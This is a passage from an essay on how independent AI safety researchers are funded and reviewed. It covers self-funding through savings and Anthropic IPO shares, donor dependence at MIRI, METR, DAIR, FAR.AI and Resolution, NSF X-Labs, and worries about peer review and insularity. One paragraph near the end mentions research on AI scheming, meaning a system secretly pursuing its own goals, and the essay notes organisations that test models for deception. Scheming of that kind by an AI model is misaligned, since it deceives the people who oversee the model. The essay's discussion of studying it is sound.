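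Ruth would need 375 readers paying $10 a month each to cover $45,000 a year, before fees and tax. Losing one would cut her income by less than 0.3%, so no single reader could influence her much. But they might all leave for the same reason. People who subscribed to read about AI treaties may not stay for a year of reading about medieval trade leagues, and Ruth expects to have nothing worth publishing for three years. She could write about her reading and failed models in the meantime, which some subscribers would enjoy, but the writing would take time from the research.

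Readers also have to find a researcher before they can pay, so reader income works better for someone who already has an audience than for a mathematician changing fields.

### Gwern Branwen

Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous writer on AI, statistics and many other subjects. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in August 2024, Branwen said that patrons gave about $900–1,000 a month and that savings from buying Bitcoin early covered the rest. The savings could support Branwen's writing for a long time "but not forever", so Branwen spent as little as possible.

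The interview became known for the claim that Branwen lived on $12,000 a year. The interviewer inferred that figure from the patrons' money, but savings also paid for part of the living costs, so the true total must have been higher. Branwen still spent little, living far from any big city, rarely travelling or eating out, and going without health insurance. When a bedroom floor began to collapse, it was repaired with scrap wood and a joist.

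A researcher withdrawing 4% a year would need about $285,000 of capital to match what the patrons paid. Even a modest following can therefore make savings last much longer if the readers keep paying.

Branwen used the freedom in ways that few funders would have accepted. Branwen worked on some essays on the site from 2009 to 2024. Since the mid-2000s, Branwen had been reading arguments that more computing power would by itself lead to powerful AI, and at first thought them ludicrous, but results kept coming in that fitted them. In 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3, Branwen wrote an essay setting out the case. According to the interviewer, almost nobody outside OpenAI had such a detailed theory at the time. A researcher with a one-year grant to study the same question in 2010 would probably have concluded that the arguments were wrong.

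The same freedom let Branwen spend a great deal of time designing the website, which a manager would have stopped, perhaps rightly. Readers have complained that this effort would do far more good if it went into writing. Branwen did not defend the work as benefiting society, and said "I do it because I'm selfish and I like it."

Branwen did not recommend this life to anyone, and attributed it to luck with Bitcoin, good health and being content to live "like a monk". Asked about moving to San Francisco, Branwen said that $50,000–100,000 a year would be enough to do it "in a heartbeat". The interview ended with a request for donations, which brought in a six-figure sum over the next few years. Branwen began spending much more time in the Bay Area in May 2025. People who can raise money this way have usually spent years building a readership.

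### Computing costs

Branwen's forecast required a lot of reading and very little equipment. For her treaty question, Ruth needs books, a laptop, some trips to archives and perhaps a university library card. Philosophers and many theorists have similarly low research costs, so they can spend nearly all of their savings on living expenses.

Experiments on large AI models are much more expensive. Suppose a data-centre graphics processor rents for $3 an hour. Using one for 20 hours a week costs $3,120 a year, and Ruth's $200,000 would still last 50 months. Running eight of them day and night costs $17,280 a month, which, with living expenses, would use up the same savings in less than ten months. A self-funded researcher can study small models, or test a large one through a company's paid service, but cannot repeatedly train large ones.

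Even a very wealthy researcher can't match the companies' spending. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, notes in Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, that Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. Some discoveries depend on spending of this kind. Branwen gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, whose designers learned that cutting back its search through possible moves could produce better models. They could learn this only because they could afford to train many versions.

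### Three scientists with private means

Paying for one's own research used to be common. The English aristocrat Henry Cavendish, who measured the density of the Earth in the 1790s, had family money and no need to please an employer. He was also free to leave his results unpublished, and physics lost the benefit of much of his work. He published fewer than twenty papers, and the work he kept to himself included electrical experiments that anticipated Coulomb's law and Ohm's law. James Clerk Maxwell edited and published these experiments in 1879, almost seventy years after Cavendish died, and by then others had made the same discoveries.

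Charles Darwin's money came from his father, a doctor and shrewd investor, and from his wife's family, the Wedgwoods. This let him spend eight years on barnacles and about twenty on natural selection before publishing the theory. But he still needed specimens and facts from a huge network of correspondents, including pigeon breeders, botanists and colonial officials. His wealth also couldn't protect him from competition. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing much the same theory, and Darwin hurried to publish.

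Lord Rayleigh had a private laboratory on his estate in Essex. His income came largely from farmland and fell when agriculture slumped in the late 1870s, which was one reason he took a professorship at Cambridge in 1879. He went home after five years. He later found that nitrogen taken from the air was slightly denser than nitrogen made from chemicals, and wrote to the journal *Nature* to ask if anyone could explain it. The cause was a new gas, argon, which he identified with the chemist William Ramsay.

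All three could choose slow or unfashionable problems. Rayleigh is the most like a researcher today who lives on investments, because he had to go back to an employer when one kind of asset fell in value. But these three are famous because they succeeded. Many other gentlemen spent a fortune on science without finding anything, and less is known about them.

### Living on AI company shares

The largest new group of people who could pay for their own research works at AI companies. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees held shares and options worth about $232 billion, or $44 million each on average, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026). A few very large holdings raise that average. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and that nearly all had at least $1 million. These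 figures come from a model of the company's pay. The holdings are worth less to anyone who plans to leave soon, because staff normally have to stay for a set time before they own their shares outright.

Lock-up agreements limit when insiders can sell their shares. Fore reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and will be able to sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the first-day allowance also covered former employees. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that insiders can sell more shares on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and more after each later earnings report until they can sell everything.

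Suppose an employee has vested shares worth $10 million at the offer price of $83, and tax takes half of every sale. Selling 10% of the shares on the first day leaves $500,000, which would pay Ruth's living costs for eleven years. Selling another 35% of the original holding at the same price brings the total to $2.25 million, which gives a permanent income of $90,000 a year at a 4% withdrawal rate, with more than half the shares still unsold. If the price halves before the second sale, the income is $55,000 a year.

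The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of 21%. In the MarketWatch opinion column, an investor argues that the release of so many locked-up shares could push the price down further. There is a recent precedent. Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it went public, which hurt employees who had held on to theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

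OpenAI's staff have fewer chances to sell because the company is still private, and Sam Altman has said it will not list before 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). But the company occasionally arranges sales. In August it bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026).

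Not every researcher who owns shares can sell them yet. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July after eight months as a researcher, as saying he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after a listing and a lock-up period. He thought the shares could plausibly lose half their value. If they did, and half of the rest went in tax, he would have $175,000, which would cover less than four years of Ruth's expenses. Ho left to start a company that sells training data, so he was not trying to live on the money. A researcher who wanted to live on similar shares would need another income until at least 2027.

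Vesting schedules can also influence when people leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months over the dangers of AI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that staff must stay for six months before any shares vest, so he left with none, though he still has equity in OpenAI, where he worked before. Two more months at Anthropic might have paid for years of research. Coxon said one advantage of leaving without shares was that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company.

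A researcher who lives on Anthropic shares has the same conflict of interest as a donor who holds them, except that a fall in the price also reduces the money the researcher has to live on. If Ruth had $1 million in shares, a one-fifth fall in the price would cost her more than four years' expenses. She could remove most of this conflict by selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments, but she may have to wait up to a year for the lock-up to end.

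Former employers have sometimes had more direct influence, through equity they could take back. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released former staff from such promises. Until then, an employee who planned to live on OpenAI shares had a strong reason to avoid research that might embarrass the company.

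It is too early to know how many people will use their shares this way. Few former employees have said publicly that they live on company equity while doing independent safety research. Many may prefer to give the money away, start companies or stay in their jobs.

### Colleagues, readers and access

Personal wealth lets a researcher choose the problem, but most research also depends on other people. *Early lessons about independent exploration* (2024), an essay based on experience in machine learning, defines a research field as a community that shares a small set of problems and a set of methods for attacking them. By that definition, Ruth doesn't have a field yet. Historians of institutions, game theorists and chip engineers each know part of what she needs, and she has to persuade them that her question is worth their time.

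Researchers can get some help for free on mailing lists and online forums. Wei Dai calls himself an "independent researcher", and the research organisation Forethought describes him as a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, AI safety and decision theory. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* he writes that his best ideas came from taking part in such lists and forums. He felt embarrassed to admit that he mostly comments on other people's posts and occasionally writes down an idea of his own. The method takes only time, but it requires a forum where capable people are already discussing the problem.

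Branwen also relies on arguing with people online, mainly for the motivation to write. According to the interview, a writer who works alone can be completely wrong and become a crank, or can be worn down by failing to convince anyone. Branwen has seen many independent writers become bitter and stop. A self-funded researcher does not have to submit work for formal review, so there may be no one to step in before either happens.

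Institutions also provide routines that a researcher may notice only after leaving. After two years on his own, Matuschak (2021) wrote in *Reflections on 2020 as an independent researcher* that he was grateful for the freedom but had to "grope around in the dark" for structures that an employer would normally supply.

Access to AI companies may be the hardest thing for a self-funded AI safety researcher to replace, though research on the durability of treaties doesn't require it. An employee who leaves an AI company with $10 million loses access to its unreleased models, its internal data and conversations with the people who built the models, and usually remains bound by confidentiality. Published research is an imperfect substitute. Branwen complains that papers present a neat account of how an idea arose and omit the trial and error behind it, which led outsiders to underestimate the importance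 of computing power for years. A researcher who needs to examine a model before its release still needs the company's consent, which it can refuse or make conditional.

### Who can afford it

In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, the median net worth of American households headed by someone under 35 was about $39,000. Even if all of it were cash, it would support Ruth for ten months. People with children, debts or poor health need more than she does, and many foreigners need an employer to keep their visas. Branwen managed on little money partly by going without health insurance, which is a serious risk.

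Researchers who fund themselves can study whatever they like, but the field as a whole can still end up with a narrow range of problems. Early Bitcoin buyers and AI company staff tend to have technical training and to have thought about the future of technology in similar ways. They will probably choose some problems that no foundation would fund, but they are less likely to choose questions that would occur first to a diplomat or a historian of medieval leagues. Such people may know a lot about why treaties fail, but they are unlikely to have made a fortune from Bitcoin or AI company shares.

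## How much freedom do independent research organisations give?

A historian of medieval leagues without Bitcoin wealth could study treaties full-time by working at an independent research organisation, and so could Ruth Calder. She would have a salary and colleagues, and somebody else would apply for the grants. But a manager could move her to another problem, and would have to keep donors willing to fund the whole organisation.

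### What an organisation adds to a grant

An employer pays for many things that an independent researcher has to cover with a grant. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, the institute spent about 10 cents on benefits and 7 cents on payroll taxes for every dollar of salary. Management and general costs, including rent, were 26% of its budget. A fiscal sponsor might charge Ruth only 7%, but she would still have to find her own office and health insurance.

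Resolution, the new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, can offer researchers more than most independent organisations can. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its founders promise pay well above the norm at nonprofits and universities, though they cannot match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. They also plan to spend heavily on computing for experiments and for AI models that help with proofs.

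The founders of Resolution also want researchers from different areas in the same building. They argue that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, separate organisations that share ideas only every six months will have few chances to learn from one another (six in three years, for example).

A registered charity can take foundation grants without a fiscal sponsor, but its status restricts some of its work. MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy update that being a charity somewhat limited its policy programmes, so it worked closely with organisations that had more freedom to campaign.

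Size also helps an organisation work with AI companies. Resolution expects companies to keep some of their best models from the public for long periods, and to share them only with outsiders who have invested in security. If adequate security cost $2 million a year, it would come to about $33,000 per person in an organisation of 60, but $400,000 per person in a team of five. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the six levels of confidentiality used by METR, a testing organisation that companies sometimes trust with unreleased models. An independent researcher would have trouble offering companies similar protection.

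### Who chooses the projects

Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment at Timaeus, which later became part of Resolution. Tenure is the strongest promise a university can make that a researcher will be free to choose their own problems. Resolution makes a weaker promise to its research directors, a handful of whom will have "substantial autonomy" over their area's research, culture and hiring, but will report to Irving.

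Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, so most of its researchers will work for a director. They may have plenty of freedom if the director likes their ideas. A researcher whose problem fits none of the existing research areas would have to persuade Irving to add a new one, and the founders say they are willing to add areas. The founders worry that safety research inside AI companies has converged on too few approaches, and that the same could happen at Resolution. To prevent this, they intend to keep several approaches going at once and support other independent groups.

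At MIRI, senior leaders choose the direction, and staff can disagree but cannot overrule them. In 2023 the leaders prioritised policy and communications over research. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term, and wanted more people doing experiments.

In MIRI's accounts, spending on research fell from $3.25 million in 2024 to $1.76 million in 2025, while spending on outreach rose from $1.76 million to $3.80 million. The launch of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares probably inflated the 2025 outreach figure. But MIRI counts most of its AI governance work as research, so technical alignment received only part of the 2025 research spending. A tenured professor who disagreed with a department's new priorities could have kept working on the same problems.

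Donors can sometimes protect a researcher from such a change. At the end of 2025, MIRI held $192,911 that donors had restricted to the Eisenstat Research Program. This kind of restriction reduces the organisation's freedom but may increase the researcher's.

MIRI's governance team now works on questions close to Ruth's, and has published a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. But the team wants to produce detailed proposals that politicians can use straight away, so a manager might reasonably ask Ruth which clauses would get a treaty through its first ten years, and tell her to leave the remaining 190 years for later.

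The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) promised at its launch that researchers would set the agenda. Its founder, Timnit Gebru, had co-led Google's AI ethics team and left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper criticising large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. A year later, DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) described an institute where researchers around the world could study AI in ways rooted in their own communities.

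Gebru said that the incentives in industry, and in elite universities with close ties to it, did not allow the kind of work she wanted to do (The Next Web, 2021). One early project, which few AI companies would have a reason to fund, used AI to analyse aerial images of a region where many poor people lived. It suggested that most of the vacant land had become housing for the wealthy between 2011 and 2017.

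### Explaining a new direction to donors

MIRI could change direction without asking donors partly because it already had their money. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave it tokens that it sold for $15.6 million. Under the terms described in MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), it could spend $2.5 million a year for four years and the rest in 2025. These terms limited how quickly MIRI could spend the money but left it free to change what the money was for. In 2024 MIRI spent almost $6.5 million but raised less than $600,000 in contributions and grants.

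By late 2025 MIRI needed donors again. It expected to end the year with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, and it prefers to keep two years' spending in reserve. MIRI therefore set out to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI, 2025). It said it didn't know how many past funders would also support its communications and governance work.

On the EA Forum, a potential donor asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the past several years. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the institute seeks money only from people who will let it try "a bunch of different weird things" without justifying each one. He wrote that donors who want to buy a known product should give more of their money to others. The questioner objected that other charities whose plans change still explain which past projects succeeded and what they cost.

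That seems a fair objection. Sabien did then name successes, including the book. He also said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, although he still thought it had been the right bet. An organisation that can admit this to donors has considerable freedom, but it gives up donors who want a clearer link between their money and a result.

About 350 people gave $1.8 million to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it, for a total of $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. Returning donors supplied 62% of the individual gifts, so many old supporters accepted the new direction. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

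Moskovitz supplied 61% of the $16.3 million, and the 350 small donors supplied 11%. Together with the $10 million MIRI expected to have anyway, the money would last a little over three years if MIRI spent $8 million a year. MIRI will not need Moskovitz's approval during that time, but it may find the next fundraiser much harder if he does not give again.

Donors may come to regret giving an organisation this much freedom. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, donated a very large sum to the Future of Life Institute in dog-themed tokens that he had been sent without asking. Malwa (2026) reports that he had liked the institute's broad plans for reducing existential risk. He now fears that its political campaigning on AI could prove authoritarian and counterproductive, though he praises some of its recent work. He can criticise the institute publicly,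 but he no longer controls the money. Other donors who hear about this may prefer to give less or attach more conditions.

### Company access without company money

METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Some of this work requires cooperation from the companies it reports on. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. The rule on employees excludes much of the new wealth from Anthropic's stock market listing.

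None of the companies pays METR's staff, but they give METR free use of their models, in an amount it describes as significant. If a company withdrew this, METR would have to pay for the usage or run fewer experiments, so the companies have some influence over its costs.

Refusing company money also makes it harder to pay for staff. METR has to judge increasingly complicated arguments about why a model is safe, so it needs people who understand how the companies train and protect their models. Barnes, who founded METR, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it competes directly with the companies for such people. METR has to raise enough from other donors to pay them.

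METR's freedom to choose projects depends on how much access to AI companies they require. It could run a randomised trial of AI coding tools without any company's permission, and found that experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much the tools helped them. Its Frontier Risk Report, which examined AI agents used inside companies, required Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part, according to METR's *Why donate?*. A company that disliked the result could decline next time. Working with four companies makes this less serious, because one refusal would not end the project and outsiders might ask why that company had dropped out.

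Consulting and investment can also limit an organisation's freedom to choose its research. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021) reported that Gebru planned for DAIR to rely increasingly on consulting. If a client paid $100,000 for a study that cost $80,000, the client would choose the subject and DAIR would have only $20,000 left for its own questions. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has turned to investors. It has grown from eight people in 2023 to about forty, and Manifund estimates that its company raised about $20 million in 2026. Investors usually want something the company can sell, so they may be less patient than a foundation with research that has no customer.

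### Counting funders

FAR.AI, which works on robustness and deception in AI systems, has been trying to avoid dependence on one donor. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments made during 2025 and named five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by an association of leading AI companies. FAR.AI said the mix would help it stay independent, offer researchers longer-term jobs and survive changes in funding.

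| Organisation | Who chooses projects | How long the money lasts | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Senior leaders | Just over three years at $8m a year | About 350 small donors, but 61% of recent money from Moskovitz |
| FAR.AI | The organisation, within its own research agenda | No term announced | Five principal supporters |
| Resolution | Research directors under Irving | No term announced | Coefficient only, at first |
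| METR | METR, with company consent for some projects | No term announced | More than a dozen |
| DAIR | Its researchers | Ford grant to September 2026; MacArthur grant for 22 months from 2025 | Five foundations at launch |

The number of funders is not very informative unless we also know how much each one gives. FAR.AI did not give a breakdown in its announcement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation for it was only about 3% of $30 million. If one of five funders supplied 80% of the money and the others 5% each, they would be equivalent to about 1.5 equal-sized funders by the concentration measure used earlier. Some funders also share a donor. Moskovitz gives through both Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so an organisation supported by both could lose two grants if he changed his mind.

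DAIR is less exposed to Moskovitz's funding decisions. The Washington Post reported that it started with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. None of these is among the main funders of AI safety research. They funded Gebru out of an interest in civil rights and public interest technology. A researcher who can describe the same problem in terms of both safety and rights may therefore have two separate groups of funders to approach.

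Ford and MacArthur have also let DAIR decide how to spend their money. Ford Foundation's *General Support* lists $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026, and MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists $800,000 in general operating support. Together, the grants provided about $96,000 a month while both were running. But each lasts only 21 or 22 months, which is short for a slow project, and they started close enough together that DAIR may have to replace both at around the same time.

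Gebru wants a bigger change. She said in Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* that funding for American science should not depend on corporations or the military. She also said that some research costs less than people think, citing Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organisation that built its own computing cluster for work on reviving languages. An organisation that needs less money can choose research that fewer funders would support.

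Having many funders can reduce freedom. If five foundations each pay for a different named project, managers may have nothing left for a new idea, and they have five sets of reports to write. Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows that one funder can give both general support and money for specific purposes. Coefficient gave the group $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, and earlier that year gave it $2.7 million for a tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing.

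The first $108 million of Resolution's $160 million grant is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Neither condition is tied to a research topic, but both reward growth, so having three people spend two years thinking would do little to bring in the extra money.

If Resolution employed 60 people at $400,000 each per year, including overheads, and spent another $12 million a year on computing, the $108 million would last three years. Its founders hope to raise money from more sources once they can show success, so they may want visible results well before the money runs out. They also chose to stay outside the AI companies because they "might need to yell" if alignment turned out to be very hard. That would be easier if Coefficient were not their only funder, although nothing suggests that Coefficient would object.

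### When the largest funder leaves

A hypothetical organisation with twelve employees spends $3 million a year. Each employee costs $220,000, including $20,000 for computing. Rent, accounting and insurance cost another $360,000 in total. The organisation raises exactly what it spends and has $1.5 million in unrestricted reserves, enough for six months. One of its funders then stops paying without warning.

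| | Funder supplied 80% of income | Funder supplied 30% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income lost | $2.4 million | $900,000 |
| Monthly shortfall if nothing else changes | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| Time until reserves run out | 7.5 months | 20 months |
| Employees the remaining income can support | 1 | 7 |

The third row follows from a simple rule. If an organisation was breaking even, its reserves will last for

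(months of spending in reserve) / (share of income lost).

An organisation with $1.5 million in reserve, enough for six months of spending, would last 7.5 months after losing a funder that provides 80% of its budget, or 20 months after losing one that provides 30%. To last 20 months after losing the larger funder, it would need $4 million in reserve.

If finding a new funder takes six months, the director who lost 80% has six weeks to spare. This director would probably start dismissing people well before the money ran out, since an organisation that waits until month seven cannot pay staff through their notice periods. The director who lost 30% has more than a year to spare and could wait to see who else might pay.

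The missing $2.4 million is also harder to replace than the missing $900,000. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives no more than $150,000, so it would take 16 grants of that size to fill the gap. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research programmes, described this difficulty in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* The person who assessed its application at the Long-Term Future Fund rated it second-highest, but the fund could not afford it. Apart had won grants from smaller funders but still depended on a large one from Open Philanthropy.

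Organisations set very different reserve targets. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent very large amounts of suffering, aims for 12 months of reserves, according to its *Center on Long-Term Risk Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*. By the rule above, those reserves would last 15 months if it lost 80% of its income. MIRI's target of two years of reserves would last 30 months after the same loss.

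New money does not always make an organisation more financially secure, because the organisation may spend it on growth. When the research organisation Forethought published its *2025 Fundraiser*, it had enough money to run on its existing budget until mid-December 2026. It asked for $3.9 million to expand and to keep running until June 2027. Forethought studies subjects such as AI-enabled coups and the governance of space, so it is one of the few employers that might want Ruth to work on her two-hundred-year question. Forethought would still have had to raise more money well before she finished.

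A dominant funder can affect the agenda without withdrawing its money. If Ruth annoys the funder of her personal grant, she risks her own income, but a director who annoys a dominant funder risks the income of everyone on the staff. Gebru wrote in the Guardian that antagonising a potential funder could cost her colleagues their jobs as well as her own. When one funder supplies 80% of the budget, a director may treat a casual remark at lunch as an instruction, even if the funder meant nothing by it. A funder who supplies 30% can still cause trouble, but the director can refuse a request and keep most of the staff.

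Large funders know about this pressure, and general support with several years' notice would remove much of it. Stan reports that Redwood Research, for example, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. A grant of that size can make a research group very secure while it lasts, even without other support.

### Public money for independent teams

Until recently, an organisation like FAR.AI would have sought tens of millions of dollars mainly from philanthropists. In 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) began offering similar amounts to independent teams in other fields. When NSF launched the first round of its X-Labs programme in May, it said the programme could spend up to $1.5 billion over ten years on full-time teams outside the usual institutions.

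The idea came partly from think tanks. In August 2025 Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress proposed 25 federally funded X-Labs that would use AI for science, each with $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. He wanted flexible grants for teams rather than for single projects, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The NSF's version is smaller. *NSF Tech Labs Will Award Up to $50 Million Per Year* (Klein, 2026) gives the same yearly range but a minimum of four years. Four-year awards would cost $40 million to $200 million each, so the budget could pay for 7 to 37 of them.

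Teams will have what the NSF calls "operational autonomy". They could presumably hire an engineer without a university's approval, which the Future of Humanity Institute had to seek through many emails. But the NSF chooses the topics and pays teams as they reach agreed milestones. Its first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems. By November 2026, it had added three more, on AI for physical systems, biology and new kinds of computing. It wants teams to turn early ideas into platforms that private investors will pay to expand.

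Milestones suit this goal, since an investor needs to know whether a quantum component works. In the economic model of research described earlier, the case for directing scientists is also strongest near the end of a line of work. Milestones work badly for open questions. Suppose a team receives $10 million a year, of which $4 million depends on building a prototype by month 18. If the team learns in month 10 that the prototype is based on a mistake, it has to renegotiate, build it anyway or give up the $4 million.

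X-Labs has changed little for AI safety so far, because none of its five topics is about it. It does show that the American government will consider funding independent organisations on the scale of Coefficient's largest grants. If a later topic covered AI safety, an organisation such as FAR.AI could use the money to reduce its dependence on philanthropists. But an organisation that got 80% of its income from the NSF would still depend on one dominant funder, and the NSF has recently cancelled many grants for political reasons.

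The agency asked the public in September to suggest more topics. Hardware that lets inspectors check how a country is using its AI chips might qualify, since it is a physical technology with possible buyers. Ruth could join a team to build it if she were willing to work on inspection. But a lab that has to produce something investors will pay for would have no use for a study of whether the treaty itself could last.

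## Who checks research done outside universities?

Suppose Ruth Calder lives on grants for three years and finishes a paper on how long a treaty limiting dangerous AI could last. She estimates from the history of thirty old treaties that such an agreement would have a 0.5% chance of collapsing each year. Its chance of surviving for two hundred years is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. But she found her thirty treaties in general histories, which mostly mention agreements that lasted. If the true yearly risk is 2%, the chance of surviving for two hundred years is less than 2%.

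A historian would probably spot this mistake within an hour, while a game theorist checking Ruth's proofs might never notice it. At a university, she would have presented the paper at a seminar, and a journal editor would have sent it to two or three specialists. Reviewers catch mistakes and tell authors about earlier work they have missed, though they can also push academics towards safe topics. Working independently, Ruth can publish the paper without anyone else reading it first.

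### Where independent researchers publish

Many alignment researchers post their work on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the Forum, and a job in alignment is not enough. Non-members have to post on LessWrong and hope that a member or moderator promotes their work.

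Researchers also post preprints, which are papers that no referee has yet approved, and send some of them to conferences, which matter more than journals in machine learning. The table is based mainly on a comparison by the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal whose organisers have a reason to stress the faults of the alternatives.

| Where the work goes | Who judges it | Main weakness |
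|---|---|---|
| Forum post or preprint | Anyone who is interested | Only the most popular work reliably gets expert attention |
| Conference workshop | Reviewers who apply a low bar | Poor filter, and no formal publication |
| Machine learning conference | Reviewers from a limited pool, often other authors | Rushed reviews, and a preference for short-term gains in what AI can do |
| Traditional journal | Specialists chosen by an editor | Slow, and often unfamiliar with alignment |
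| Grant application | A funder's staff or evaluators | They judge the plan and the person more than the results |

### Judging a paper and judging a person

Funders examine the work of many independent researchers more closely than anyone else does. A reviewer assesses whether a finished paper's claims are true and supported by the evidence, while a funder uses past work, references and a plan to judge whether the researcher is likely to do something valuable with the money.

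A funder can be right to pay for research that will probably fail, but a journal would be useless if most of its papers were wrong. Suppose a donor thinks Ruth has a 10% chance of producing a result worth $2 million to the world. The expected value is $200,000, so an $80,000 grant is worth making. That Ruth received the grant is therefore very little evidence that her finished paper is correct.

Academics usually face two judgements, first from a grant panel on their promise and later from referees on their results. An independent researcher may face only the judgement of promise, repeated every year. A funder considering a renewal does look at finished work, but may do so only briefly, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators had to.

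A LessWrong commenter who had talked to funders complained that they decide mostly on "superficial markers" and rarely examine technical details. The commenter suspected that spreading the money more evenly would not be much worse. In the same discussion, John Wentworth argued that private donors could pick out useful work better than politicians could, because most of these donors had understood the alignment problem well enough to care about it before it was fashionable. Both may be right, since a donor can understand why alignment matters without being able to check a proof.

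The markers are somewhat informative, since grantees with a record of similar work seemed to do better in Sempere's follow-up. But if a researcher's past work consists of forum posts that no specialist has examined, a funder who counts those posts as a track record is trusting whoever praised them.

### The complaint about insularity

An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that AI safety researchers escaped the slowness of academia by building their own system of training, funding and publishing, but lost much of the outside scrutiny that academia provided. Transformer has little obvious reason to exaggerate this community's faults, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also largely funds the community.

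David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia tended to give three reasons for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write that kind of paper, and they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying for someone like Ruth, because she has never met the historian who could correct her paper.

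Transformer also reports that people in the field are closely connected. A founder and several researchers at METR used to work at leading AI companies, and METR has hired people from Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. Many researchers in the San Francisco area have friends or partners at the companies or organisations whose work they might need to criticise. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew. Hiring acquaintances saves time, but a friend may criticise a weak argument too gently or share the assumption behind it.

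Two examples suggest that the research itself has suffered. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research from the 1960s and 1970s on teaching language to apes. Many of the ape researchers wanted their animals to succeed and read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield and his colleagues worried that scheming researchers, a small and overlapping group who already expected AI to be dangerous, might make the same mistake. They wanted stricter studies partly because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

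Transformer relies on interviews and examples and does not measure how often insularity leads to errors. The article acknowledges that academics also befriend, hire and marry one another.

Ahmed and colleagues studied the community more systematically in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They looked at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these four activities reinforce one another, so that recruiting people and producing knowledge become part of the same process. A computer science student might join a reading group, learn from a forum which problems matter, take a job at an AI company, and then return to the same forum to find out which research is good.

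If Ahmed and colleagues are right, a mistaken assumption could survive for a long time, because the people who judge a newcomer's work learned the subject in the same places as the newcomer. One alignment prize contest, for example, had four judges, including Wentworth and Nate Soares of MIRI. A commenter who had skimmed their publication records thought the four had one first-author paper between them at a top machine learning conference. They may still have been the best people to assess ideas about alignment, but an outsider would have had trouble telling whether they were.

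Ahmed's study explains how beliefs spread and does not test whether they are false. Economics departments also train the people who later referee economics papers. The difference is that an economist at a university usually needs approval at some point from people outside their own circle, such as an appointment panel or an editor they don't know.

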